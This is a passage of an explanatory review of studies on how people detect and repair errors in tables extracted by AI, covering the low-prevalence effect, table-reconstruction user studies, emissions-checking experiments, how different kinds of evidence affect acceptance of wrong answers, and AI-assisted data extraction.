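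$f$ matters even more and is harder to estimate. If the reviewer spoils one correct cell in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the good table goes from ten errors to about four, and the break-even falls to 0.14%. A reviewer who checks the source before changing anything should come closer to one in a thousand than one who changes whatever looks odd.

Adding reviewers can catch more errors but can also introduce more. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) calculated that if people who had inspected a spreadsheet alone had pooled their finds in groups of three, a group would have corrected 81% of the errors on average. But a group could also pool its false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly changed a different 1% of the correct cells, the bad table would end up with 38 errors, more than the 24.5 that one reviewer left. In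 practice, the reviewers would probably make some of their wrong changes in the same cells, and they could check each other's changes before making them.

The formula counts all errors equally, so a misspelled product name weighs as much as a sales figure that is ten times too high. $N$ should be the number of cells in the reference table, because a row the AI left out has no cells in the copy.

### People miss more when there is less to find

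The calculation used the same detection rate for both tables, which is probably too simple. In visual search experiments, people look for a target among other objects, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

In the best-known experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did, according to *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007).

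Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw a rare target but pressed the wrong key because they had got so used to answering "no". They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and other objects, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed without the correction key | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
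| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Without the key for correcting answers, people again missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. With it, the remaining difference was not statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect misses when people can correct themselves. This would be good news for spreadsheets, where a reviewer can always go back to a cell. But each group had only ten people, and in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

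In a 2003 laboratory study of radiology, Gur and colleagues found that the frequency of disease did not affect how accurately readers separated diseased from healthy cases. A later reanalysis of the same data showed that readers' confidence ratings did change with frequency. Both findings can be true, because people may be just as able to tell a target from a non-target, yet want more evidence before they report one.

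For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. With these included, about 1% of the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same hundred cases in a laboratory session and missed 12%. The comparison is imperfect because they also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study. Still, they missed more cancers in the hospital, even though they had more reason to be careful with what they took to be real patients.

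The overall evidence for the low-prevalence effect is strong. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. People checking tables rarely get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect for them. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

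Reluctance also reduces false alarms. In Fleck and Mitroff's group without the correction key, false alarms fell from 0.70% of the pictures without a tool to 0.06% as tools became rare. If those rates held for table cells, the formula implies that in 1,000 cells with 2% errors, a reviewer who behaved as people did when tools were common would leave 2 errors and spoil about 7 correct cells. One who behaved as people did when tools were rare would leave about 6 errors and spoil fewer than one correct cell. The total falls from about 9 to 7, but more of the AI's own errors survive. Whether that is better depends on which mistakes do more harm.

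People also seem more likely to miss a type of target when that type is rare, even if other types are common. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a huge number of searches by people playing a game in which they looked for illegal items. When an item appeared more than 1% of the time, players found it in 92% of cases, but when it appeared less than 0.15% of the time, they found it in only 27%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same holds for tables, a reviewer who finds plenty of wrong digits could still overlook a single misplaced subheading.

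Scanning pictures for a hammer is not much like checking numbers against a report. Labelling images for AI systems is a little closer to office checking, and *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found the same pattern there. As targets became more common, people missed fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

### Why studies may make reviewers look too vigilant

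In the study by Beck and colleagues, 57% of the scored figures were wrong. Researchers use such high error rates for a practical reason. If only 1% of figures were wrong, a participant would have to check about 400 to come across four errors. People spent 48 seconds on each of the later screens, and at that pace the checking would take more than five hours. Evans and colleagues had the same difficulty, and say that reading thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory would have been prohibitive.

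Planting many errors in a study's tables may make participants more alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to make people miss fewer rare targets. The only one that worked was mixing in short runs where targets were common and people received feedback, and it also raised false alarms. So a study with many planted errors could overstate how often people catch errors in everyday use, and how often they change entries that were already correct.

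Telling people that there are errors probably has a similar effect. Mehrotra and colleagues' participants knew their job was to fix the table, while someone at work may open it only to use the numbers. Attention may also drift in a long, mostly correct table. In an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

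How far the visual search findings apply to tables depends on whether reviewers think about errors per cell or per table. If 1% of cells are wrong, independently of one another, a table of 100 cells has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. A reviewer who thinks "there's usually something wrong in these" may stay alert even though nearly every cell is right. The visual search experiments can't settle this, because participants made a separate decision about each picture. Participants with no personal stake could also be less careful than people checking their own budget, which would lower the detection rate in a study. A study that includes many errors and tells participants to expect them is still more likely to overestimate than underestimate detection in everyday work, but subtracting a fixed amount wouldn't reliably correct the rate.

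An organization could get a better figure by copying the hospital study. It would put known errors into tables that staff were going to review anyway, at a rate low enough not to stand out, and correct any that the staff missed before anyone used the numbers.

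## Which errors are hardest to find and repair?

People repairing an AI's copy of a table seem to have the most trouble with row headings and ordinary data values, and little with notes and column headings. The main evidence is the user study of TEN, a Microsoft system that rebuilds tables from copied text. Participants repaired two AI copies of each table, one more likely to be missing content and the other more likely to have it in the wrong place. The study is small, and some of its results are fragile.

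### Two copies of every table

Mehrotra and colleagues recruited 21 people who had used Excel on at least eight days in the past month and had some experience with financial tables. The study's 20 tables came from balance sheets, earnings reports and other company documents, and averaged 52 rows and about five columns.

Both copies of a table came from TEN, but with different prompts. The structure-first prompt told the model to work out where rows and sections begin before writing the table, and to include all the content. The other asked for the table and told the model to think step by step.

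Participants saw the correct table, repaired one copy in Excel, answered three questions about it, and then did the same with the other copy. Each person worked on two to four tables. Three people worked on each of the 20 tables, which produced 60 pairs of repaired copies.

In pilot sessions, people focused on things like fonts, spacing and formulas, so the researchers asked participants to consider only structure and data. The researchers also asked participants to do only a sample of any repetitive repair, such as adding many similar rows, so the effort ratings are partly based on work that participants imagined doing.

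All three questions used seven-point scales. For accuracy, participants rated their agreement that the copy "accurately replicates the structure of the original table". This wording doesn't mention the data, so someone could reasonably give the top rating to a copy with a wrong digit. Participants also rated how easy it was to verify the copy and to fix it, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy).

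### Higher accuracy, but not clearly less work

| Average rating | Structure-first copies | Step-by-step copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.97 | 4.30 | 0.02 |
| Ease of verifying | 5.45 | 5.30 | 0.51 |
| Ease of fixing | 5.68 | 5.25 | 0.08 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. By that standard, participants found the structure-first copies more accurate but no easier to verify or fix.

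The paper's abstract, by contrast, describes TEN's tables as "consistently preferred for ease of verification and correction", with participants favouring them in over 60% of cases. But a majority of that size is weak evidence in such a small study. If people had no preference, a split of 37 to 23 or wider would occur by chance in about one in eleven studies. The results section is more accurate, and reports no significant difference in the effort needed for verification or correction.

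That doesn't prove the versions were equally easy to use. The 0.43-point gap for fixing may well be real, and a larger study might confirm it. The gap for verifying is only 0.15 points.

Individual answers also show that a difference in accuracy doesn't always come with a difference in repair effort, or vice versa. In 43 of the 60 pairs, the participant rated one copy as more accurate, but in 11 of those they reported no corresponding difference in repair effort. In the other 17 pairs, the accuracy ratings were equal, yet five participants found one copy harder to fix. A company that picks the more accurate of two AI systems therefore won't necessarily reduce its reviewers' work.

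### Omissions in one version, misalignment in the other

The researchers labelled 385 repairs in the recordings, 179 on structure-first copies and 206 on step-by-step copies. For each version, they counted how many of the 60 repaired copies received each type of repair at least once.

| Repair | Structure-first copies | Step-by-step copies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 17 | 42 | below 0.001 |
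| Modify | 26 | 21 | 0.405 |
| Delete | 19 | 21 | 0.832 |
| Realign | 40 | 28 | 0.004 |

The step-by-step version left out more content, while the structure-first version misplaced more. The largest difference was in subheadings, which people repaired in 27 step-by-step copies but only seven structure-first ones. The prompts probably explain much of this. The structure-first prompt included instructions to look for labels that begin a new section and to leave nothing out, so the model kept more of the labels and numbers but still had to decide where to put each one.

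The p-values in this table come from McNemar's test, which uses only discordant pairs, meaning pairs where one copy received the repair and the other didn't. The paper doesn't report how many there were in each direction, but readers can calculate the counts from the totals and the odds ratio, which here is the number of discordant pairs in one direction divided by the number in the other.

Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the step-by-step copy received an addition, and $c$ the number in which only the structure-first copy did. Pairs where both copies received one are in both totals, so they cancel out when one total is subtracted from the other:

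$$b - c = 42 - 17 = 25$$

The paper gives an odds ratio of 6 for additions, so $b = 6c$. Then:

$$6c - c = 25 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 5, \quad b = 30$$

If the prompts made no difference, each of these 35 pairs would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would happen about twice in 100,000 tries. The same arithmetic gives splits of 14 to 2 for misalignment and 21 to 1 for subheadings.

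### Which repairs felt hardest

To see which repairs made the work harder, Mehrotra and colleagues went back to the discordant pairs. For additions, they used 35 pairs to compare each person's ratings of two copies of the same table, one that needed an addition and one that didn't. The comparison is therefore not affected by some people rating everything as easy or some tables being harder than others.

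They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks in each direction. Suppose three people rate the copy with additions 4, 3 and 2 points lower than the other copy, and a fourth rates it 1 point higher. The differences rank 4, 3, 2 and 1, so the ranks add up to 9 for the lower ratings and 1 for the higher one. If additions made no difference, the two sums would usually be close.

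In the table below, a lower rating means harder work. "With" is the average for copies that needed the repair, and "without" is the average for the other copy in each pair.

| What needed repair | Pairs | Fixing: with / without | p-value | Verifying: with / without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 35 | 4.71 / 5.66 | 0.013 | 5.11 / 5.51 | 0.190 |
| Modify | 25 | 4.36 / 5.68 | 0.008 | 4.52 / 5.52 | 0.012 |
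| Delete | 22 | 5.50 / 5.14 | 0.452 | 5.45 / 5.09 | 0.354 |
| Realign | 16 | 4.63 / 5.81 | 0.022 | 4.69 / 5.56 | 0.036 |
| Column heading | 21 | 5.57 / 5.14 | 0.293 | 5.38 / 5.10 | 0.373 |
| Row heading | 21 | 3.76 / 5.76 | 0.002 | 4.29 / 5.57 | 0.010 |
| Subheading | 22 | 4.68 / 5.77 | 0.045 | 5.36 / 5.73 | 0.357 |
| Note | 9 | 5.89 / 5.56 | 0.380 | 5.44 / 5.44 | 1.000 |
| Data | 18 | 4.17 / 6.00 | 0.001 | 4.28 / 5.44 | 0.012 |

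Modifying and realigning made a copy significantly harder both to verify and to fix. Adding made it significantly harder only to fix.

Errors in row headings and data values had the largest effects. Fixing row headings had an average rating of 3.76, the only average on the difficult side of the scale's midpoint. For fixing data values, one of the two rank sums was zero, so nobody in those 18 pairs gave the better rating to the copy that needed data repairs. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that row headings and data are hard to locate and work on because they are embedded in the table. There are also more of them. For example, a table with 52 rows and five columns has about ten times as many row headings as column headings.

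Deleting had no significant effect on effort. Some fabricated content is easy to spot and does little harm. For example, in a revenue table that the paper prints, the bottom row of each block has no heading. TEN's copy adds the heading "Total", which is correct.

A much worse fault in the same copy is that it omits the year above each block of figures. The original has one block for each year, with 2022 at the top and 2020 at the bottom. Someone who assumed that the oldest year came first would conclude that revenue had fallen from $9.0 billion to $7.4 billion, when it had risen. Typing in the three years is quick, but a reviewer who only compares the figures would never notice that they are missing.

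A bank's table in the same paper shows why misalignment takes work to correct. Its nine columns of numbers give the average balance, interest and yield for each of three years. Some rows have only the three balances, with blanks between them. The copied text loses those blanks, so the balances stand next to each other and an AI could easily put the 2022 balance under interest for 2023. TEN put some of this table's values in the wrong cells, which Mehrotra and colleagues blame on the repeated headings and the lost layout. To repair such a row, a person has to work out which of the nine columns each number belongs in.

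Missing and misplaced content also affected the accuracy ratings. People rated copies as more accurate when they needed no additions (p = 0.002), while the result for misalignment just missed significance (p = 0.051). Misalignment had only 16 pairs, compared with 35 for additions, which made significance harder to reach. The effect size, which allows for the number of pairs, was 0.53 for additions and works out at about 0.49 for misalignment, so these results don't show that people mind misplaced values less.

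### How well the findings hold up

The tests treat the 60 pairs as independent, but they came from only 21 people. Comparing each person's two ratings removes any general tendency to rate things as easy, but not a dislike of, say, moving cells, which could affect all of that person's pairs.

The pairs are also not independent, because three people repaired the same two copies of each table. If the AI dropped a row from one copy, that omission could be counted three times. The 30 pairs in which only the step-by-step copy received an addition could come from as few as ten tables, and the five in which only the other copy did could come from as few as two. A split of ten tables to two has a p-value of about 0.04, so the difference in omissions would still be statistically significant, but only barely. For misalignment, the split could be as small as five tables to one, which would raise the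 p-value to about 0.22.

That is the worst case, because it assumes that all three reviewers of a table made the same types of repair. They can't always have done so, because the counts of 17, 28 and 40 aren't multiples of three. In at least one copy, some reviewers made an addition and others didn't. Perhaps somebody missed an error or repaired it in a different way.

Another problem is that Mehrotra and colleagues report no correction for multiple tests, though the table of difficulty ratings has 18 p-values. If none of the repairs affected effort, about one of the 18 would still fall below 0.05 by chance, on average. Ten did, so they are unlikely to all be flukes, but some could be.

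The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. Only the effects of row headings and data values on fixing fall below that. This strict standard can discard real effects. The milder Benjamini-Hochberg method is designed to keep false findings to about 5% of those it accepts. It also retains the effects of additions on fixing, of modifications on both fixing and verifying, and of row headings and data values on verifying. Misalignment is borderline for fixing and does not pass for verifying.

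The result for misalignment also depends on what counts as misalignment. A second table of fixing difficulty in the appendix uses slightly different labels, including a separate one for whitespace. It has 23 pairs for misalignment instead of 16, with ratings of 4.96 and 5.57 and a p-value of 0.115. The effect is in the same direction but about half as large and no longer significant. The pair counts for modifying also differ, but by less. The odds ratio implies 23 discordant pairs, while the difficulty tests used 25.

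The finding on misalignment is stronger because the misaligned copy was the structure-first one in 14 of its 16 pairs. People generally found structure-first copies slightly easier to fix, which would have pushed the result the other way. The finding on additions is weaker because the copy that needed them was the step-by-step one in 30 of the 35 pairs, so the test can hardly separate the effect of adding from whatever else made those copies harder to fix. Many of the additions may also have been subheadings, since the step-by-step version also accounts for nearly all the discordant pairs for subheadings.

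The most important limit concerns finding errors. Because participants got a hint when they missed a crucial one, the study has no detection rate.

The hints may also have distorted the ratings, because people answered the questions after finishing the repair. Someone could overlook a missing row, type it in after the researcher pointed it out, and then sincerely report that the copy was easy to verify. This may partly explain why additions had no significant effect on verifying. The study is therefore better evidence about repairing omissions than about finding them.

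### Finding what isn't there

Older research on human error suggests that omissions are among the hardest errors to find. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), proofreaders find nearly 90% of spelling mistakes when the result isn't a real word, but only about 70% when it is. People find about half of logical errors in mathematics, and a much smaller share of omissions. When people inspected spreadsheets cell by cell, their detection rate was close to 90% only for typing errors and wrong cell references in short formulas. It was far lower for logic errors and omissions.

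A wrong number in an AI's copy, such as the false 45 for juice, is usually like a misspelling that produces another real word.

Aurigemma and Panko also found that detection depended on the type of error. Students who didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors found 54 of the 97 errors (56%). They caught 69% of execution errors, where the builder had the right idea but carried it out wrongly, and 48% of mistakes, where the idea itself was wrong. The counts for the two types add up to 50 rather than 54, so these two percentages are approximate.

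Panko adds that an omission is especially hard to detect when it comes from misunderstanding the situation. If the builder of a forecast never thought of a cost, the forecast looks complete to anyone else who hasn't thought of it.

Omissions are easier to find and repair in a copied table, because the source contains whatever is missing. If the source has 52 rows and the copy has 51, counting the rows shows that something is wrong. The low detection rates for omissions in spreadsheets therefore shouldn't be applied directly to copied tables. They are more relevant to a workbook that an AI has built from scratch, where there may be no original to compare it with.

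The effort of repair also depends on how much is missing. *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies. Most of the faults were partly correct answers that lacked a minor detail, such as the range of a measurement. The paper describes these as easy for a human checker to fill in. TEN's participants found repair harder when they had to add missing content, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a missing range is one value in a known place, while a missing subheading or block of rows changes the table's layout.

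In the orthopaedic test, the models also made errors that left no gap. They sometimes linked a surgical technique to the wrong operation, confusing a patient's first surgery with a later revision. The technique did appear in the study, so a checker who only looked for it there would have accepted the entry.

### Is it worse to lose a value or to misplace it?

In *From Diagnosis to Correction*, Xiao, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared the output of four recent AI systems with images of real tables and found nine recurring types of failure, including omission and misalignment. They then built a test of 916 difficult tables. The best system scored 85 out of 100 for similarity to the correct tables, although recent systems score above 93 on a standard benchmark. Because the researchers chose kinds of tables that cause failures, the test doesn't show how common each error is in ordinary work.

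Based on the trade-off in their study, Mehrotra and colleagues recommend keeping as much of the source as possible when accuracy is critical, even if some of it ends up in the wrong place. When the copy has to be easy to verify, they recommend prioritizing correct and well-aligned values.

The advantage of keeping everything is that a reviewer can drag a misplaced number to the right cell without going back to the document to retype it, and there are no dropped sections to overlook. But the number misleads readers until someone moves it. In the drinks company's table, putting iced tea's 30 under January to March reports sales in a quarter when there were none, whereas omitting the iced tea row only leaves readers without information about the product.

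Totals show another difference between the two errors:

| Copy | Jan–Mar total | Apr–Jun total | Half-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 245 | 294 | 539 |
| Iced tea row missing | 245 | 264 | 509 |
| Iced tea's 30 under Jan–Mar | 275 | 264 | 539 |

A reviewer who checks only the half-year total will notice the missing row but not the misplaced number, because moving a value within the table doesn't change the total. Checking only the April to June total shows an error in both copies, but that total is 264 in each, so the reviewer can't tell which error is which. The reviewer needs the totals for both quarters to distinguish them.

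*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades errors by their likely effect on a reader. An error is critical if it can mislead someone, as swapped column headings can, and major if it leaves a visible gap, such as a missing value whose caption is still there. A single critical error should lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least ten points out of 100, and a major one by at least five. The researchers based the grades on their judgment rather than measured harm, and they invite users to set different ones for their own purposes.

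On this view, a misplaced value is usually worse than an empty cell. That seems right for a table people will use without checking, but it conflicts with the advice to put coverage first when accuracy is critical. How much harm an omission does depends largely on whether readers can see it. They can see that something may be missing if the iced tea row is there but its sales are blank, but if the whole row is gone, the remaining three products look like a complete list, which can be as misleading as a number in the wrong quarter.

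Keeping everything is therefore better when someone will compare the copy with its source, because the reviewer then has all the values and mainly has to check their positions. If nobody will make that comparison, an AI that can't tell which quarter the 30 belongs to would do better to keep the iced tea row, leave both cells empty and note that the figure needs checking.

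## How often do people accept a wrong value?

In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, the largest on this question, people seem to have accepted about a third of the wrong values they checked. They had to find the errors without the hints that participants got in the TEN study.

### Seven values to accept or reject

Each screen showed a table and a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, such as those from business travel, but not those from the electricity it buys. Participants had to find the right row and year, then apply a few rules printed below the table. For example, the figure had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage.

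Everyone saw the same ten tables. Beck and colleagues varied three other things at random:

| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| The first three suggestions | All right | All wrong |
| Rejecting a value | Only flag it | Flag it and type the right value |
| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

The combinations make eight groups of about 350 people. The seven suggestions that counted, four of them wrong, were the same for everyone.

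Some of the wrong values were much easier to catch than others:

| Error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A garbled number, for example with two digits confused | 82% |
| A real number from another year or scope | About 77% |
| A number that breaks one of the rules | 31% |

The wrong value for juice in the drinks company's table, 45, was also a real figure from another period. Most people caught errors like this when they had the source on the same screen, but they did far worse when they had to understand what the number meant.

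Participants accepted a wrong value (undercorrection) about 33% of the time. This assumes the four wrong values were one garbled number (detected by 82%), one wrong year (77%), one wrong scope (77%) and one broken rule (31%), which gives an average detection rate of 67%. Overall accuracy was also about 67%, so overcorrection (rejecting a right value) must have been about a third too. One table probably accounts for most of the overcorrection. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was right, but only 21% of participants judged it correctly, because that required knowing two different ways to count Scope 2 emissions. For the other two right values, overcorrection works out at about 10%.

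All these rates could have been quite different with different tables. The 31% for broken rules may be the result of one hard table, so it may not apply to such errors in general. The 67% accuracy is also only 10 percentage points above the 57% that someone would have scored by rejecting all seven values without looking.

People spent almost the same time on wrong values (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), and total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. When Beck and colleagues controlled for other differences between people, those who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values.

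### Four reasons to let an error stand

The predictions came from survey research, where organizations turn people's written answers into codes and a second coder may check the first one's choice. Lyberg and colleagues described in 2012 why the second coder might accept a wrong code. Agreeing takes less effort, and people use mental shortcuts instead of judging each case. Liking or trusting a source can also override their reasoning. Because people expect a system to be logical, they may assume an odd answer has a good reason.

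Beck and colleagues turned the first three ideas into hypotheses about AI. They tested effort by making half the participants type the right value, and shortcuts by having the AI perform well or badly at first. For trust, they measured people's attitudes to AI. They did not test the fourth idea because they could neither manipulate nor observe what people expected of the system. They added a hypothesis that a bonus would improve accuracy. They registered all four hypotheses before the study, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

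| Condition or group | Accuracy | Undercorrection | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to type the right value | 68%, against 66% | Higher | Lower |
| First three suggestions wrong | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Slightly higher, perhaps by chance |
| Less favourable to AI | Higher | Lower | Higher |
| Bonus on offer | No meaningful change | No meaningful change | Slightly higher, too little to matter |

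In their text, Beck and colleagues put a number only on the first of these effects and describe the others by direction.

### When rejecting a value means more work

People accepted more wrong values when they had to type a correction, but their overall accuracy was two points higher (p = 0.028). Beck and colleagues emphasize the first result in the abstract of the journal version, published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

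These people missed more errors than the others but were still more accurate because they also rejected fewer right values. Two percentage points of accuracy over seven values is 0.14 more good decisions per person. Since they did worse on the wrong values, they must have made at least 0.14 more good decisions on the three right ones. Overcorrection, or rejecting right values, must therefore have fallen by at least 0.14/3, or about five percentage points. After controlling for age, sex, attitudes and other differences, the researchers found no change in accuracy but still found fewer corrections and less overcorrection.

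The extra step made people reject fewer values, both correct and wrong. A plausible reason is that they wanted to save effort, which fits the well-known finding that survey respondents give fewer "yes" answers once they learn that each one leads to more questions. But the step may also have helped some people to check. To type the right value, they first had to find it in the table, and may then have discovered that the AI's value was correct. This would explain the drop in overcorrection, but not the additional missed errors.

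Beck and colleagues suggest having one group only flag values and another correct them. The first group would then have no reason to avoid flagging, but it would probably also flag more correct values, which the second group would have to look up and restore. That seems worth the extra work when a missed error would be serious, but less so for a long list of minor figures.

### A bad start and a small bonus

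Seeing three wrong or three right suggestions in a row did not noticeably change how careful people were afterwards. Excluding participants who gave the same answer on all ten screens did not change this result. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI that three examples couldn't shift, or that they may have judged each value separately.

A third possibility is that many participants never noticed the AI's early errors. The paper describes no feedback after each answer, so anyone who accepted those errors would have thought the AI was doing well.

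This result conflicts with earlier work by Nourani and colleagues, cited by Beck and colleagues, in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three screens also give people little experience with a system. Someone who has received correct sales tables from the same AI every week for a year has much more reason to stop checking, and this experiment can't show whether they would.

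The bonus was probably too small to fairly test whether money helps. Participants earned £1.95 for the task, and only one in ten could get the extra £0.75, so the bonus was worth about 7.5 pence to an average participant. Beck and colleagues also point out that people may already have been doing their best. A larger bonus might make someone reread a row, but it wouldn't teach them how to count Scope 2 emissions.

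### Are sceptics better checkers?

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, some participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The half whose answers were less favourable caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey. The others performed much like the people who were favourable to AI. Beck and colleagues consider the unsurveyed group typical of workers recruited online in the usual way.

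The researchers could randomly assign people to a bonus but not to an attitude, so sceptics may also differ in other ways that affect their performance, such as how carefully they read tables. The finding is therefore weak support for telling staff to distrust AI, since the instruction may not produce whatever made the sceptics better at the task.

The high share of wrong values also favoured people who reject often. Of the two invented reviewers below, the sceptic catches more errors but also rejects more correct values.

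| | Wrong values caught | Right values rejected | Accuracy if 57% are wrong | Accuracy if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 72% | 36% | 69% | 64% |
| Enthusiast | 62% | 30% | 65% | 70% |

The sceptic is more accurate when 57% of the values are wrong, as in the experiment, but less accurate when 5% are. Sceptics would still be the better choice where missed errors do the most harm, as long as somebody rechecks the values they reject. The real sceptics may also have been better at telling correct values from wrong ones, and not just more willing to reject. Comparing the two groups at a lower error rate would help to show whether they were.

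The experiment also had no group that worked without AI suggestions. Some of the accepted errors may be due to automation bias, but people might have struggled just as much with the BlackBerry table without AI. Crowdworkers can't be expected to know emissions accounting, and an accountant would probably apply the rules better. The ten screens took only about nine minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people perform when they get tired.

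### Passages and explanations in place of the source

In that experiment, the AI suggested only a number. Real products often add a quotation from the source or an explanation, so the user doesn't have to search the whole document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such short evidence can replace the full text.

The researchers gave 162 online workers a table of facts about three news articles on threatened animals. The small language model that filled in the table had got all fifteen answers right, so the researchers told it to produce plausible wrong ones as well. On average, 30% of the answers given to workers were wrong. For example, an article about the capercaillie, a large grouse, in Scotland said that feeding predators elsewhere had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. A wrong version of this entry listed a 70% drop in predator sightings.

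Each participant worked with one kind of evidence. A third got the full article as a PDF, and another third got the three passages that a standard keyword search ranked closest to the answer. The rest read an explanation from a language model. The researchers told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they had actually asked the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. For some of the wrong answers, the model explained the error instead, and participants saw those explanations too.

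| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the explanations may look like a cheap way to save time. The acceptance rates show why they aren't. Let $a$ be accuracy, $p$ the share of answers accepted, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the overcorrection rate. With 30% of answers wrong:

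$$a = 0.7(1-f) + 0.3d \qquad p = 0.7(1-f) + 0.3(1-d)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $f$:

$$a - p = 0.3(2d-1) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = 0.5 + \frac{a-p}{0.6}$$

For the full article, $d$ is 0.5 + 0.142/0.6, or 74%, which means that people accepted 26% of the wrong answers. The same calculation for the other groups gives:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
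|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

These rates are approximate because the 30% is an average. But Irons and colleagues compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the people with explanations did far worse than either other group. Their overall accuracy stayed close to that of the other groups because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of the right ones.

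People who saw explanations felt about as sure of themselves as the others. Average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 with explanations or passages, and 4.1 with the full article. They didn't trust the explanations more than others trusted the passages or the article, but they did trust the AI that had filled in the table more. People who trusted that AI more also accepted more of its answers, though it is unclear which came first.

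Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation. With the passages, people didn't have to search but still had to decide. The explanation also included a recommended decision, and people who get a recommendation tend to become less involved and notice fewer errors.

For short facts, such as where a study took place, the type of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than people given explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people given passages, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Three passages may not contain everything needed to confirm a long answer, and people may reject answers they can't confirm.

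Passages also lead people to reject more right answers, which matters when most answers are right. At the estimated rates, a person using passages to check 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, would catch 40 of the errors but also reject about 151 right answers. With the full article they would catch 37 and reject 87, and with explanations they would catch 20 and reject 18. The low-prevalence effect would probably lower all these numbers. Even so, passages look like a good choice for short facts, if the reviewer can open the full source before rejecting anything.

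The model's explanation might have done less damage if the model had tried to check the answer instead of justifying it. The participants were also members of the public, with little reason to care about the data. On the other hand, Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who hadn't opened the evidence, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it. The results therefore describe only people who opened the evidence, which some people at work won't do.

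### Checking an AI's table or extracting by hand

A reviewer who misses a quarter of an AI's errors may still end up with better data than someone who copies everything by hand, because people also make copying errors. Researchers have compared the two methods for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question, often a medical one. Data extraction means entering each study's details and results in a table. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* cites a methodological review in which a single person extracting data by hand typically made errors in 15% to over 40% of cases.

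*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods of extracting data during six real reviews. Claude extracted the data and a person verified it in one method, while people did all the work in the other. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which method had produced them.

| | AI, then a human check | Humans only |
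|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Share of recorded values that were right | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Share of the required data found | 89.4% | 86.5% |

The AI-assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It was at least about as accurate as the human method, but the evidence that it was more accurate is weaker than it looks. The paper's margin of error for the 9.0%, about 0.6 points either way, matches a calculation that treats every item as independent. But the 9,341 items came from only 63 studies, and one badly written study can cause many errors, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The difference in major errors was also tiny.

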